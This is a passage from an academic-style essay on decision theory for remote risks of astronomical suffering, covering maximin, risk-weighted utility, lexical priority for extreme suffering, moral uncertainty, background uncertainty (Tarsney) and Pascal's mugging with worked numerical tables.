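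Some bounds would justify making the donation and refusing the mugger. If both choices involve 1,000 years of certain suffering, a bound above 10¹³ favours the donation that lowers the risk by one in 10 billion, and a bound below 10¹⁹ favours refusing a mugger whose threat has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being genuine. That leaves a range of six orders of magnitude. But nothing about suffering itself suggests any particular limit, and Constrained Permissivism allows a rational person to put the bound almost anywhere. Someone who chose 10¹⁶ because it gives the right answers in these two cases would be basing the bound on their judgement about those cases, so they couldn't then use the bound to defend that judgement.

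## Maximin, risk aversion and absolute priority for the worst suffering

Expected value theory gives priority to the worst outcomes only when they are bad enough to make up for being unlikely. Some people reach similar priorities by judging each option by its worst outcome alone, by holding that no amount of lesser harm can outweigh extreme suffering, or by giving bad outcomes extra weight out of risk aversion. The first two approaches can give tiny probabilities even more influence than expected value theory does. Moderate risk aversion adds little to the influence of tiny chances of harm, although it can reverse a decision when vast happiness is also possible.

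### Choosing by the worst outcome

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose a charity can fund either a reform that reduces ordinary suffering or a safeguard that makes the worst possible future slightly less bad. The entries are years of severe suffering.

| Option | Ordinary future (almost certain) | Worst future (one in a trillion) | Expected suffering |
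|---|---|---|---|
| Reform | 10⁹ | 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| Safeguard | 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10¹⁹ | about 1.01 × 10¹⁰ |

Expected value favours the reform, because choosing the safeguard will almost certainly mean nine billion more years of suffering. It would favour the safeguard if the worst future had a probability above about one in a billion. Maximin favours the safeguard at any probability above zero, and would do so even if the safeguard shortened the suffering in the worst future by only a second.

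Maximin therefore implies negative fanaticism and goes further, because the remote catastrophe needn't be much worse than the certain harm. Someone who follows maximin would accept a certain billion years of suffering to avoid a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a billion years and one second, even if the risky option would otherwise involve no suffering.

Maximin is also a poor guide to most work on s-risks because it ignores probability. A project that cut the chance of the worst future from 10% to one in a billion would leave the worst possible outcome unchanged, so maximin gives no reason to fund it. We could break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, but that would still ignore the project's effect on the probability of the worst one.

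If we apply maximin literally, it may not rank any options. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that nearly any claim that could be true has some probability above zero on our evidence. If there is a worst physically possible future, every option presumably has some tiny chance of leading to it, so all options tie. If suffering could always be worse, an option may have no worst outcome to compare. To use maximin, we first have to exclude some outcomes as too improbable, which brings back the probability thresholds it seemed to avoid.

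### When maximin might be reasonable

The philosopher John Rawls, the best-known defender of maximin, thought it was a good rule only in special circumstances. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He thought maximin suited this choice because the people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than the minimum it guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the alternatives.

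John Harsanyi replied in 1975 with the case of someone in New York who is offered two jobs, a tedious, badly paid one in the city and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the better job means flying to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, this person should stay in New York, which seems absurd when a crash is so unlikely. Defenders of Rawls can answer that the case lacks the features he listed, since we know roughly how safe flying is and the better job is worth a lot.

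S-risks have some of those features, since their probabilities are unreliable and their outcomes are unacceptable. But a donor who funds s-risk research gives up the chance to help people suffering now, and it is hard to see how they could care little about that. The donor also gets no guaranteed minimum in return, because the research might lower the risk but can't remove it.

Later writers have restricted the rule further. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) keeps Rawls's conditions and adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein defends an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which supports special measures against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, but takes account of what the measures cost. Gardiner's condition would exclude Pascal's mugger, and attention to costs would probably exclude the safeguard in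 the table. These restrictions make the rule much more sensible, but they don't settle whether s-risks should take priority. People who think digital minds could never suffer will deny that most s-risk scenarios are realistic.

### Extra weight for bad outcomes

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory takes probabilities into account but lets people give more weight to the worse outcomes of a prospect. If u(x) is the utility of outcome x, the value of the prospect is the sum, over all its outcomes, of

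[r(probability of x or better) − r(probability of better than x)] × u(x)

The risk function r rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², worse outcomes get more weight than their probability and better outcomes get less.

A person with r(p) = p² evaluates a prospect as if it would happen twice and only the worse result would count, because the chance that two independent tries both reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does. A loss with probability p then gets a weight of 2p − p², which is 75% for a 50% risk, 1.99% for a 1% risk, and about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ for a 10⁻²⁰ risk. Small risks get about twice their probability as weight, which is far too little to make a 10⁻²⁰ risk important if it wasn't already.

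This kind of risk aversion also adds little to tail dominance. If suffering follows a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, the worst 1% of futures' share of the total rises from 37% to 40%. At σ = 3, their share rises from 75% to 76%. The worst futures get twice the weight, but the total nearly doubles too, because most of the suffering was already in bad futures.

Other risk functions can have much larger effects. With r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), a loss with probability p gets a weight of √p. A 50% risk has a weight of 71%, close to the 75% above, but a 10⁻²⁰ risk has a weight of 10⁻¹⁰, ten billion times its probability. Two people with these different functions could therefore respond to coin tosses in almost the same way but disagree completely about remote catastrophes. Buchak's theory allows both functions, and it is hard to see how anyone could know which one describes their own attitude to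 a 10⁻²⁰ risk.

### Pettigrew's challenge to longtermists

Risk aversion matters more when a prospect includes small chances of both vast happiness and vast suffering. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers four possible futures. Value is measured in years of extremely happy human life. In each long future, ten billion people are alive at any time for a billion years. The last column gives the weights for r(p) = p¹·⁵.

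| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Suppose a donation can raise or lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities adjust in proportion. Lowering the chance of extinction adds about a billion happy years in expectation, so expected value theory favours lowering it. But with the risk-averse weights, the long miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the long happy one, so the risk-averse theory favours making extinction more likely. This result doesn't require extreme risk aversion. For example, a birdwatcher with the same risk function would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new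 species the same as seeing about 35 for certain. In this model, the recommendation changes when the risk function's exponent is about 1.4.

The argument depends mostly on giving less weight to a small chance of happiness. The long happy future's weight is about 1/300 of its probability, while the long miserable future's weight is only 1.5 times its probability. If the long happy future were three times as valuable, the recommendation would reverse.

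Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion may apply to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. In one example, the leader of eight roped climbers has to decide, without consulting them, whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Five would continue and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a decision that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Many future people will presumably be cautious too. In the published version, Pettigrew presents this as a challenge to longtermism, not as a case for hastening extinction.

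Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a duty to avoid significant risks of harm without consent explains the climbing case better. They also point out that our choices affect which people will exist and how those people feel about risk. Suppose someone can have a child now, whose life is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, or a different child later, whose life will certainly be satisfactory. The first child would grow up to be cautious and the second to love risk. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk favours the option the parent rejected.

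Their stronger reply is practical: even if preventing a long miserable future is the priority, we can work on its causes directly, for example by trying to prevent permanent totalitarianism. In Pettigrew's model, the donation that hastens extinction lowers the chance of a long miserable future by only about one in a trillion, and also makes good futures less likely. A project that achieved the same reduction by turning miserable futures into mediocre ones would be about 70% more valuable on the risk-averse weights. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that realistic ways of causing extinction, such as war, would probably make a miserable future more likely.

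They also describe a case in which the theory has a strange implication. Two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias (worth 100 each) and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias (worth −100 each). An extinct planet is worth 0. With r(p) = p², leaving both alone is worth −4, so someone who follows the theory would prefer both to be extinct. This person can end civilisation on their own planet now, which puts the other out of reach, or wait for a 50% chance of being able to reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there too. Acting now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5. Under the theory, they should therefore act now, even though this gives up the chance to prevent a gamble that the theory ranks below extinction.

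### Suffering that nothing else can outweigh

Lexical views hold that some harms are worse than any amount of certain lesser harms. Knutsson (2016) finds it plausible that torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort, and that no amount of good can counterbalance some forms of torture. These views don't need a sharp boundary. As the Center for Reducing Suffering argues, suffering can become unbearable by degrees, and one clearly unbearable experience can still be worse than any amount of clearly bearable discomfort.

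Lexical priority depends on how intense suffering is, not on how much of it there is. On its own, it gives no reason to favor preventing an s-risk over helping a patient in agony today, since both involve extreme suffering. But it could give a remote chance of extreme suffering priority over every milder problem.

If we model extreme suffering as infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero has infinite expected badness, just as any chance of the infinite reward in Pascal's Wager has infinite expected value. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor who can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs. The first has a 20% chance of causing a fatal reaction, the second 1%, and the third one in 100 million. If death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have the same infinite expected badness, so comparing their expected badness gives the doctor no reason to choose the safest.

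Smith follows Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) in measuring the graver harm separately and considering lesser harms only to break ties. This correctly selects the third drug. But if we treat extreme suffering this way, a 10⁻³⁰ chance of one hour of torture outweighs a trillion certain headaches. The theory requires only that the remote harm be extreme, whereas even a negative fanatic would require it to be large enough.

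Huemer argues that lexical views have no good way to handle risk. If any chance of the graver harm takes priority, the views are absurdly demanding, because almost everything we do has some chance of causing it. If the harm takes priority only when it is certain, the views are irrelevant, because almost nothing is certain. If it takes priority only when its probability exceeds some threshold, acceptable acts can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and each of two treatments would bring great benefits of a lesser kind but has an independent 0.9% chance of causing extreme suffering. Each treatment is permissible whether or not we give the other, but giving both is forbidden because the combined risk is about 1.8%.

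Huemer uses criminal trials to show that applying the threshold to the combined risk of all our actions doesn't work well. Any court system that convicts people without absolute certainty will eventually punish someone innocent. To keep the total risk below a threshold, courts would need stronger and stronger evidence as the number of trials grew. Limiting the risk to each individual is no better. With a limit of 10% per person, it could be permissible to end a war by destroying one of ten cities at random, which would certainly kill a million people, but not by an attack with a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person.

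Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than those that are sufficiently improbable. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson have raised three objections to this, and Smith has replied to them. The framework would be hard to apply to s-risks in any case, because nobody knows what would be normal in a future with digital minds.

In *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, Vinding (2022) defends these views by arguing that they are less demanding in practice than they look. We can't be sure how intensely others suffer, so helping those who seem to suffer mildly may also prevent some extreme suffering. Suppose we can help either a billion small animals, each with a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering, or a million larger ones, each with a 51% chance. Any given small animal probably can't suffer extremely, but the expected number that can is 100 million,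 compared with 510,000 of the larger ones. Efforts to improve cooperation, knowledge and values can also reduce extreme suffering indirectly, so the priority doesn't restrict people to a narrow set of projects.

This is a good answer to the complaint that lexical views would make us ignore mild suffering. But it still lets a tiny difference in expected extreme suffering outweigh everything below it, which was the original problem. Vinding does suggest supplementing expected value with other rules of thumb when the probabilities are unreliable.

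Vinding also describes a version that is lexical only in practice. On this version, extreme suffering is finitely bad but worse than all the mild suffering that could physically occur. Suppose an hour of the worst agony is as bad as 10⁵⁰ hours of mild headache. A 10⁻⁶⁰ chance of that agony then matters less than a second of headache, so Huemer's objection no longer applies. But a 10⁻²⁰ chance still outweighs 10²⁹ hours of headache, so in most cases anyone is likely to face, the theory has the same implications as a strictly lexical one.

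### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Someone who rejects fanaticism might still admit that it could be correct. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under a popular approach to moral uncertainty, this admission is enough to make them act as a fanatic. They assume that each theory the person takes seriously ranks simple prospects by expected utility, and that the person does too. They also assume a counterpart of Ex Ante Pareto: the person prefers one prospect to another if at least one theory ranks it higher and none ranks it lower, and is indifferent if every theory ranks them equally. Harsanyi's theorem, with theories in place of people, then gives the person's utility function as a weighted sum:

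u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Every weight α is above zero, so if any theory puts no limit on how bad suffering can be, the sum has no limit either, and the person must be a negative fanatic.

Suppose someone gives nearly all the weight to a theory that limits badness to 10¹² years of suffering, and a weight of one in a billion to a theory that counts every year equally. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰ years then counts for about 10¹¹ years, far more than a certain thousand years. They could avoid this result by making the second weight smaller, and the theorem doesn't specify a minimum. With a low enough weight, they would be a fanatic in principle but never in any realistic choice. However, such a low weight would be hard to justify for a theory they thought had a reasonable chance of being right.

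Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, reaches a similar conclusion through a chain of comparisons. Suppose we are unsure whether value has a limit. Gaining 10 billion units of value if it has no limit seems better than gaining 50,000 units if it has one. If value has no limit, a fanatic would rather have a one-in-a-googol (10⁻¹⁰⁰) chance of infinite value than the 10 billion units. By transitivity, the remote chance is better than the 50,000 units. A commenter, Michael O'Connor, objects that this assumes a common unit for measuring value across theories. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the argument needs only clear cases in which something is better on one theory than something else is on another. Someone who rejects all comparisons between theories would still reject the first step. Beckstead and Thomas's argument avoids this dispute because it works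 with any positive weights.

One way to avoid this problem is to follow only the theory we think most likely to be true, as Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman propose. But someone who was 51% confident in a bounded theory would then ignore fanaticism entirely, and might have to reverse their priorities if their confidence fell by two percentage points. Another is to deny that there are any interesting rules for handling moral uncertainty, as Brian Weatherson might. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their result could also count against using expected utility to handle moral uncertainty.

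The theorem applies only to theories that rank prospects by expected utility. This excludes maximin and lexical views, and it excludes Buchak's theory unless r(p) = p. The restriction doesn't help much with lexical views. If we added a lexical view to the sum and treated extreme suffering as infinitely bad, that view would override every theory with finite stakes, even with a weight of one in a trillion.

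## Uncertainty about suffering that no choice affects

Bounded utility functions, tail discounting and risk-weighted theories all disagree with expected value theory about extreme gambles. Philosophers usually describe these gambles in isolation, but the world also contains an unknown amount of happiness and suffering that our choices can't change. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) argues that the theories agree much more often once we take this unknown amount into account.

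Background uncertainty is uncertainty about value that our present choice doesn't affect. For example, we don't know how well the lives of past animals went, or whether there is life in distant galaxies. Tarsney's argument combines this uncertainty with stochastic dominance, which favours one option over another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Bounded utility, tail discounting and Buchak's theory all respect this principle.

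### How a background changes the comparison

Suppose three years of suffering lie ahead. A clinic would certainly prevent one of them, while a gamble has a 50% chance of preventing all three. The gamble prevents more suffering in expectation (1.5 years), but it doesn't dominate the clinic, because it might prevent none.

Now suppose there is also an unknown number of years of suffering that no choice affects. The chance that this background suffering totals n years or more is (10/(10 + n))², which is about 50% for four years and 1% for 90. The table shows the chance that total suffering reaches each level.

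| Total suffering | Clinic alone | Gamble alone | Clinic with background | Gamble with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year or more | 100% | 50% | 100% | 91.3% |
| 3 years or more | 0% | 50% | 82.6% | 79.6% |
| 5 years or more | 0% | 0% | 59.2% | 56.9% |
| 10 years or more | 0% | 0% | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| 50 years or more | 0% | 0% | 2.97% | 2.93% |

With the background included, the gamble is less likely than the clinic to reach any total above zero. It therefore dominates, although neither option has changed.

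For example, the clinic leaves two years of suffering, so the total reaches ten years if the background is at least eight. If the gamble succeeds, it leaves none, which keeps the total below ten when the background is eight or nine. If it fails, it leaves three, which brings the total to ten when the background is seven. Success and failure are equally likely, but the background is more likely to be eight or nine than seven, so the total is less likely to reach ten with the gamble than with the clinic.

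This wouldn't work if the probability of larger backgrounds fell too quickly. If each extra year were only a third as likely as the last, a background of seven would be more likely than backgrounds of eight and nine combined. Any normal distribution, however wide, has this problem far enough out, because each extra year reduces the probability by a larger proportion than the last. Tarsney therefore assumes tails at least as heavy as exponential ones, which shrink by a constant proportion with each extra year.

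### Agreement, and where it stops

Tarsney proves that an option with a higher expected value than another also dominates it once we add a wide enough background with such tails. The width required depends on the range of outcomes the choice could produce. Suppose the background has a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, and its interquartile range (the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles) is ten times the range of those outcomes. An option then dominates if its expected advantages over the alternative exceed its expected disadvantages by more than about 15%.

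Tarsney also proves that, for any given background, there is a probability below which no prize is large enough to make a long shot dominate. *Exceeding Expectations* illustrates this with a gamble that has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. The gamble has a higher expected value than doing nothing if the chance of saving the two lives is above 25%. With a Laplace background that is 95% likely to lie within 500 lives of its average, the gamble dominates if that chance is above 25.2%. If the prize is 2,000 lives, the chance has to exceed only 0.025% for the gamble to have the higher expected value, but 0.3%, twelve times as much, for it to dominate. Giving the background much heavier tails without widening its 95% range raises the 0.3% threshold to 0.95%, so a wider background helps the long shot but heavier tails alone do not.

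For a choice between a sure gain s and a probability p of an astronomically large gain, the threshold is roughly

p > s / IQR

where IQR is the interquartile range of the background. The sure gain lifts the total past a given level only if the background is within s of that level, which has a probability of at most about s/IQR. A large enough prize lifts the total past almost any level, but only with probability p. The long shot can therefore dominate only if p is the larger of the two.

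Below the threshold, expected value theory still requires choosing the long shot, but dominance alone no longer does. Dominance never requires choosing the sure gain in these cases, because an option can't dominate another with a higher finite expected value.

It may seem absurd that what we should do here could depend on distant aliens, and the same kind of dependence counted against bounded value functions. Tarsney defends this dependence with the story of Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, who must choose between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500 years. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose a magic box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years, often more than 10,000, with a negative total meaning years of unhappy life. The riskier choice then gives him an 18.7% chance of at least 10,000 happy years, compared with 18.6%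 for the safer one. It also gives him a slightly lower chance of at least 10,000 unhappy years, and it does better at every other level too. He can no longer defend the safer choice as a guarantee of 100 happy years, because the box might take them away.

### How wide is the background?

We have good reason to think the background has heavy tails. If the tails were thinner than exponential, we would have to distinguish between almost identical totals with more and more confidence as the totals grew, and no evidence could justify this. Also, if we give any credence to a heavy-tailed distribution, our overall distribution has heavy tails too. The heavy tails could come from the size of the universe, which has no known upper limit. Under one prior cosmologists have suggested for a finite universe, the chance of exceeding a given volume falls only a hundredfold when the volume increases a thousandfold.

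The range of possible background value also seems to be very wide. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, along with perhaps more than 10²¹ vertebrates, and we don't know whether their lives were good or bad on average. If an average vertebrate counts for a ten-thousandth as much as a human, together they count for as much as 10¹⁷ humans. Tarsney's calculations use a more cautious estimate and imply an interquartile range of around 10¹⁴ times the value of a typical human life.

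The best global health charities can save a life for about $3,500, so for a donation of that size, s is 1 and the threshold for a long shot is about 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney compares this threshold with two estimates of how much the same money could reduce the risk of human extinction. On the cautious estimate, $250 billion would reduce a 0.1% risk of extinction from biotechnology by a hundredth of its value, so $3,500 would lower the risk by 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. On the optimistic estimate, $100 billion would lower total extinction risk by a full percentage point, so $3,500 would lower it by 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Survival might not lead to an astronomically good future, so Tarsney divides both figures by 100 to get 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 3.5 × 10⁻¹².

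The first figure is below the threshold and the second is above it. Tarsney thinks the donation to prevent extinction probably dominates, since even 1% credence in the optimistic estimate gives an average of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is only three or four times the threshold, so a modest change in the assumptions could reverse the result, although a wider background distribution would lower the threshold.

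Tarsney also gives an example in which the probability is probably far too low. At any moment, you might be an asymptomatic carrier of a deadly new pathogen, and humanity's survival might depend on whether you infect anyone. You could avoid restaurants and concerts for the rest of your life and wear full protective equipment to work. Suppose this would be as bad for you as losing a tenth of a life, and would have a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving humanity. If humanity's future could contain 10⁵² lives, as Bostrom has estimated, the precautions would save 10³² lives in expectation, so expected value theory would require them. But the threshold for dominance is about 10⁻¹⁵, 100,000 times higher than the chance that the precautions would help, so someone who respects stochastic dominance can forgo them.

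### The argument applied to suffering

In the version about suffering, a clinic would certainly prevent 1,000 years of severe suffering, while a project would slightly lower the chance of an astronomical amount. If the interquartile range of background suffering is equivalent to 10¹⁴ years of severe suffering, the project can dominate only if it lowers that chance by more than about 10⁻¹¹.

For each project to dominate, the background would have to be at least as wide as 1,000 years divided by the change in probability. The catastrophe must also involve more suffering than this, or the project would have a lower expected value than the clinic.

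| Alternative to the clinic | Change in probability | Width required, in years | Passes with a width of 10¹⁴? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminating a 1 in 1,000 scenario | 10⁻³ | 10⁶ | Yes |
| One person's share of a 1% cut in that scenario's probability, with 1,000 contributors | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹¹ | Yes |
| A donation that lowers the risk by one in 10 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹³ | Yes |
| A project that lowers a 10% risk by 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁵ | No |
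| Giving in to a threat with a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being genuine | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10¹⁹ | No |

A scenario with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can therefore qualify, even if each contributor makes only a small difference to it. The threat's probability is 100,000 times too low to qualify.

The required width is the same as the break-even bound for a bounded value function. But the width of the background depends on what we know about the universe, so we have some evidence about how wide it is, whereas a person has to choose a bound.

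The threshold falls with the size of the sacrifice, so a background that protects people from giving up a thousand years for a mugger may not protect them from giving up a day. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's wallet is worth only one happy day. If a happy year counts for as much as a year of severe suffering, the threshold is one day divided by 10¹⁴ years, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Pascal gives the mugger a one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance of being honest, which is above that threshold, so stochastic dominance would probably require him to hand over the wallet. He could refuse if he thought the chance was one in 10²⁰.

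### Assumptions that may not hold for suffering

Tarsney's proofs work for harms as well as benefits, but they assume that value in different places adds up, so that suffering here and suffering in another galaxy contribute to the same total. Most people who worry about s-risks accept this. Someone who counts only the difference they make, like Barrett's difference-making discounter, will leave out the background and may still choose the clinic. As a result, they may choose an option that is less likely than another to reach any given level of total value.

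The assumption about tails is more doubtful for strong negative utilitarians, who count only suffering. On their view, value has no lower limit, but it can't rise above zero, the value of a world without suffering. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the background contains almost no suffering. In that case, if the catastrophe doesn't happen, the clinic could bring total suffering close to zero. The project couldn't, because it would leave the clinic's patients untreated. The clinic is therefore more likely to achieve the lowest totals of suffering, so the project doesn't dominate.

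This gap can change a decision. Under the exponential value function, a background that is independent of our choice never changes how options rank, even if its size is uncertain. With the bound at 10¹² years, a project that lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁰ can count for at most 100 years, while the clinic counts for about 1,000. A strong negative utilitarian with this function will therefore choose the clinic however wide the background distribution is, even though the same project passes in the table.

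People who also give happiness some weight can avoid this problem, because value then has no upper limit. But giving happiness less weight reduces how much the background can vary on the good side, and may raise the threshold.

The background must also be independent of what the project can achieve, which is questionable when we are unsure which beings can suffer. Suppose the project would prevent suffering in digital minds. If digital minds can suffer, other civilisations may have created huge numbers of them, and the background might be around 10³⁰ years. If they can't, the background might be below 10¹⁵ years, and the project would be useless. The project therefore affects only the chances of totals around 10³⁰ years or more, while the clinic is more likely than the project to keep the total below 10¹⁴ years. Neither option dominates, so someone with these beliefs could choose the clinic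 without violating stochastic dominance.

The universe may also be infinite, in which case total suffering might be infinite whatever we do. Tarsney acknowledges that it is unclear how the argument would then work, because it would depend on how we compare infinite worlds, and there is no agreed way to do that. Expected value theory faces the same difficulty.

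## Threats of vast suffering and the agents they can exploit

Threats differ from natural risks because the person making a threat can choose how much suffering to threaten. Bostrom's mugger first threatens to shoot Pascal, but drops the threat when Pascal points out that the mugger has no gun. The stranger in Yudkowsky's 2007 post makes a threat that no victim could check.

Suppose a stranger demands money that could have prevented c years of severe suffering, and threatens to cause H years if the victim refuses. If p is the chance that the threat is genuine, refusing leads to an expected pH years of suffering. An agent that minimises expected suffering therefore pays whenever pH is greater than c. If c is one year and p is 10⁻¹⁶, a threat of more than 10¹⁶ years is enough. The stranger doesn't need to know p, because he can keep naming larger numbers until the victim pays.

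This stops working if p falls fast enough as H rises. In every case in the table, a threat of 1,000 years of suffering has a one-in-a-million chance of being genuine. The entries show the expected years of suffering if the agent refuses.

| How p changes as H grows | H = 10³ | H = 10⁹ | H = 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10⁹ |
| Falls tenfold when H grows a hundredfold | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |
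| Falls in proportion to H | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Falls in proportion to H² | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ |

If c is one year, the stranger can succeed in the first two rows by making the threat large enough. In the third row, a larger threat doesn't help him, and in the fourth it makes his position worse.

### Credence that shrinks with the claim

Believing bigger threats less seems sensible, but the victim needs a reason to lower the probability at one rate rather than another. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue to show why. Pascal offers a probability that falls about as fast as the promised reward grows. The mugger then introduces a Boss, who says that for any promise of x days of bliss, 2ˣ other people are silently promising the same. The expected reward is now infinite, even after Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion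 because the story sounds crazy. He can make it finite by choosing a probability that falls faster, but his only reason for choosing it is that it lets him keep his wallet.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If one person's decision settles the fate of N people, hardly any of those people can have the same power over the others. A randomly chosen person therefore has only about a 1 in N chance of being the one who decides. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this a leverage penalty. It puts the victim in the third row of the table, where the size of the threat no longer matters.

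The force of the mugger's offer depends on the evidence for it. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the mugger offers to save lives and tears open the sky to prove his powers. The other character judges this at least a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if he is lying, so the offer becomes worth at least a billion lives, whatever number the mugger named. The character hands over five dollars while still thinking that the mugger is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky finds this odd, and says that in real life he would question the original probability instead of mechanically updating it.

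The penalty can also make people too stubborn. Suppose a physicist discovers simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy and imply that our descendants could number a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Someone who assigned a prior probability of one in a googolplex to affecting that many people would have to reject the equations, however good the evidence.

For futures on the scale of the observable universe, the penalty is much easier to overcome. Suppose an s-risk would have 10³⁰ victims and depends on the actions of the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far. The prior chance of being one of those humans is about 10⁻¹⁹, which takes only about 63 bits of evidence to overcome. Yudkowsky estimates that the eyes send the brain about a megabit of information per second, so if we take our experience at face value, we have ample evidence that we are early humans on Earth. The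 penalty therefore doesn't rule out work on s-risks, although it gives no reason to think that any particular project would help.

Hanson's argument has a further problem for people who care about animals. A commenter on the 2007 post imagined a mugger who threatens to create an enormous factory farm of pigs. If pigs never receive such threats, the victim can't argue that they would probably have been one of the pigs. Yudkowsky's later version avoids this by applying the penalty to any part of the world that could influence many others, whether or not it is a person.

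The leverage penalty may still not be enough. If p is exactly 1/H, every threat is worth one year of suffering in expectation, and the victim will give up anything worth less than avoiding that year. Yudkowsky describes someone who turns down a five-dollar offer on these terms but accepts a proportionally smaller one for a penny. He therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses, but says the problem remains wide open.

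*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that the most promising reason to refuse the mugger is near-certainty that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that credences that shrink as the stakes grow can still favour some long shots. We also risk assigning a low probability to an outcome just because it would be so bad. Yudkowsky points out that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and couldn't dismiss the possibility on the grounds that it would kill so many people.

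### Threats that might cancel out

The victim should compare the chance of the catastrophe after refusing with its chance after paying. So far we have assumed that paying makes the victim safe, but some other being might punish people who pay. In Hiller and Hasan's version of this objection, the "many muggers" response, a passer-by asks how Pascal knows that the next stranger won't give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for declining the mugger's offer. The mugger has drawn Pascal's attention to one remote possibility and away from many similar ones that favor refusing. If the possibilities for and against paying balance, Pascal can ignore them all without discounting small probabilities in general.

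They add that asking for a wallet is evidence against having magical powers. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary strangers would try this trick, but only one in a million beings with such powers would. Hearing the threat should then make Pascal about a hundred times less confident that the stranger has them. This is a good reason to distrust muggers, but by itself it only means the mugger has to threaten a hundred times as much.

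Yudkowsky objects that the risks of complying and refusing won't cancel exactly unless something requires them to. Suppose refusing has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of leading to H years of suffering, and complying has a chance 0.1% smaller. The difference is 10⁻¹⁹, so a threat of more than 10¹⁹ years still justifies complying, even if that means one year of suffering. If the imbalance went the other way, the agent would be just as strongly committed to refusing. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no reason to think either risk is greater, even if one of them is.

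That seems right for a stranger with an absurd story, but it would be less convincing if he had made smaller threats before and always carried them out. For s-risks, the reply applies to projects whose effects are so unclear that they seem as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, but not when we have good evidence that a project is more likely to help than harm.

### Refusing as a policy

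An early commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that heeding such threats would encourage more of them. The same argument is often made against giving in to kidnappers. It can hold even when most threats are credible and the victim cares only about the consequences.

Suppose a charity receives threats from people who each demand money that could otherwise prevent 10 years of severe suffering. Each threatens to cause 1,000 years of suffering if refused, and there is a 5% chance that the threat is genuine. Refusing one threat causes 50 years of suffering in expectation, so the charity does better by paying if we consider that threat alone. But if the charity is known to pay, it gets 20 threats a year and gives up money that could have prevented 200 years of suffering. If it is known to refuse, it gets only one threat a year, which causes 50 years of suffering in expectation. Refusal is the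 better policy as long as it keeps the number of threats below four a year.

The charity has to adopt the policy in advance and convince others that it will follow through. If it reconsiders each threat as it comes, it will pay every time, and people will learn that threats work.

This argument weakens as the threats grow. If each threat is of a million years of suffering instead of 1,000, refusing to pay results in 50,000 expected years of suffering annually even if the charity receives only one threat a year, while paying all 20 threateners still results in 200. Refusing would be better only if it reduced threats to fewer than one every 250 years. If the threatened harm can grow without limit, refusing is better only if it deters every threat.

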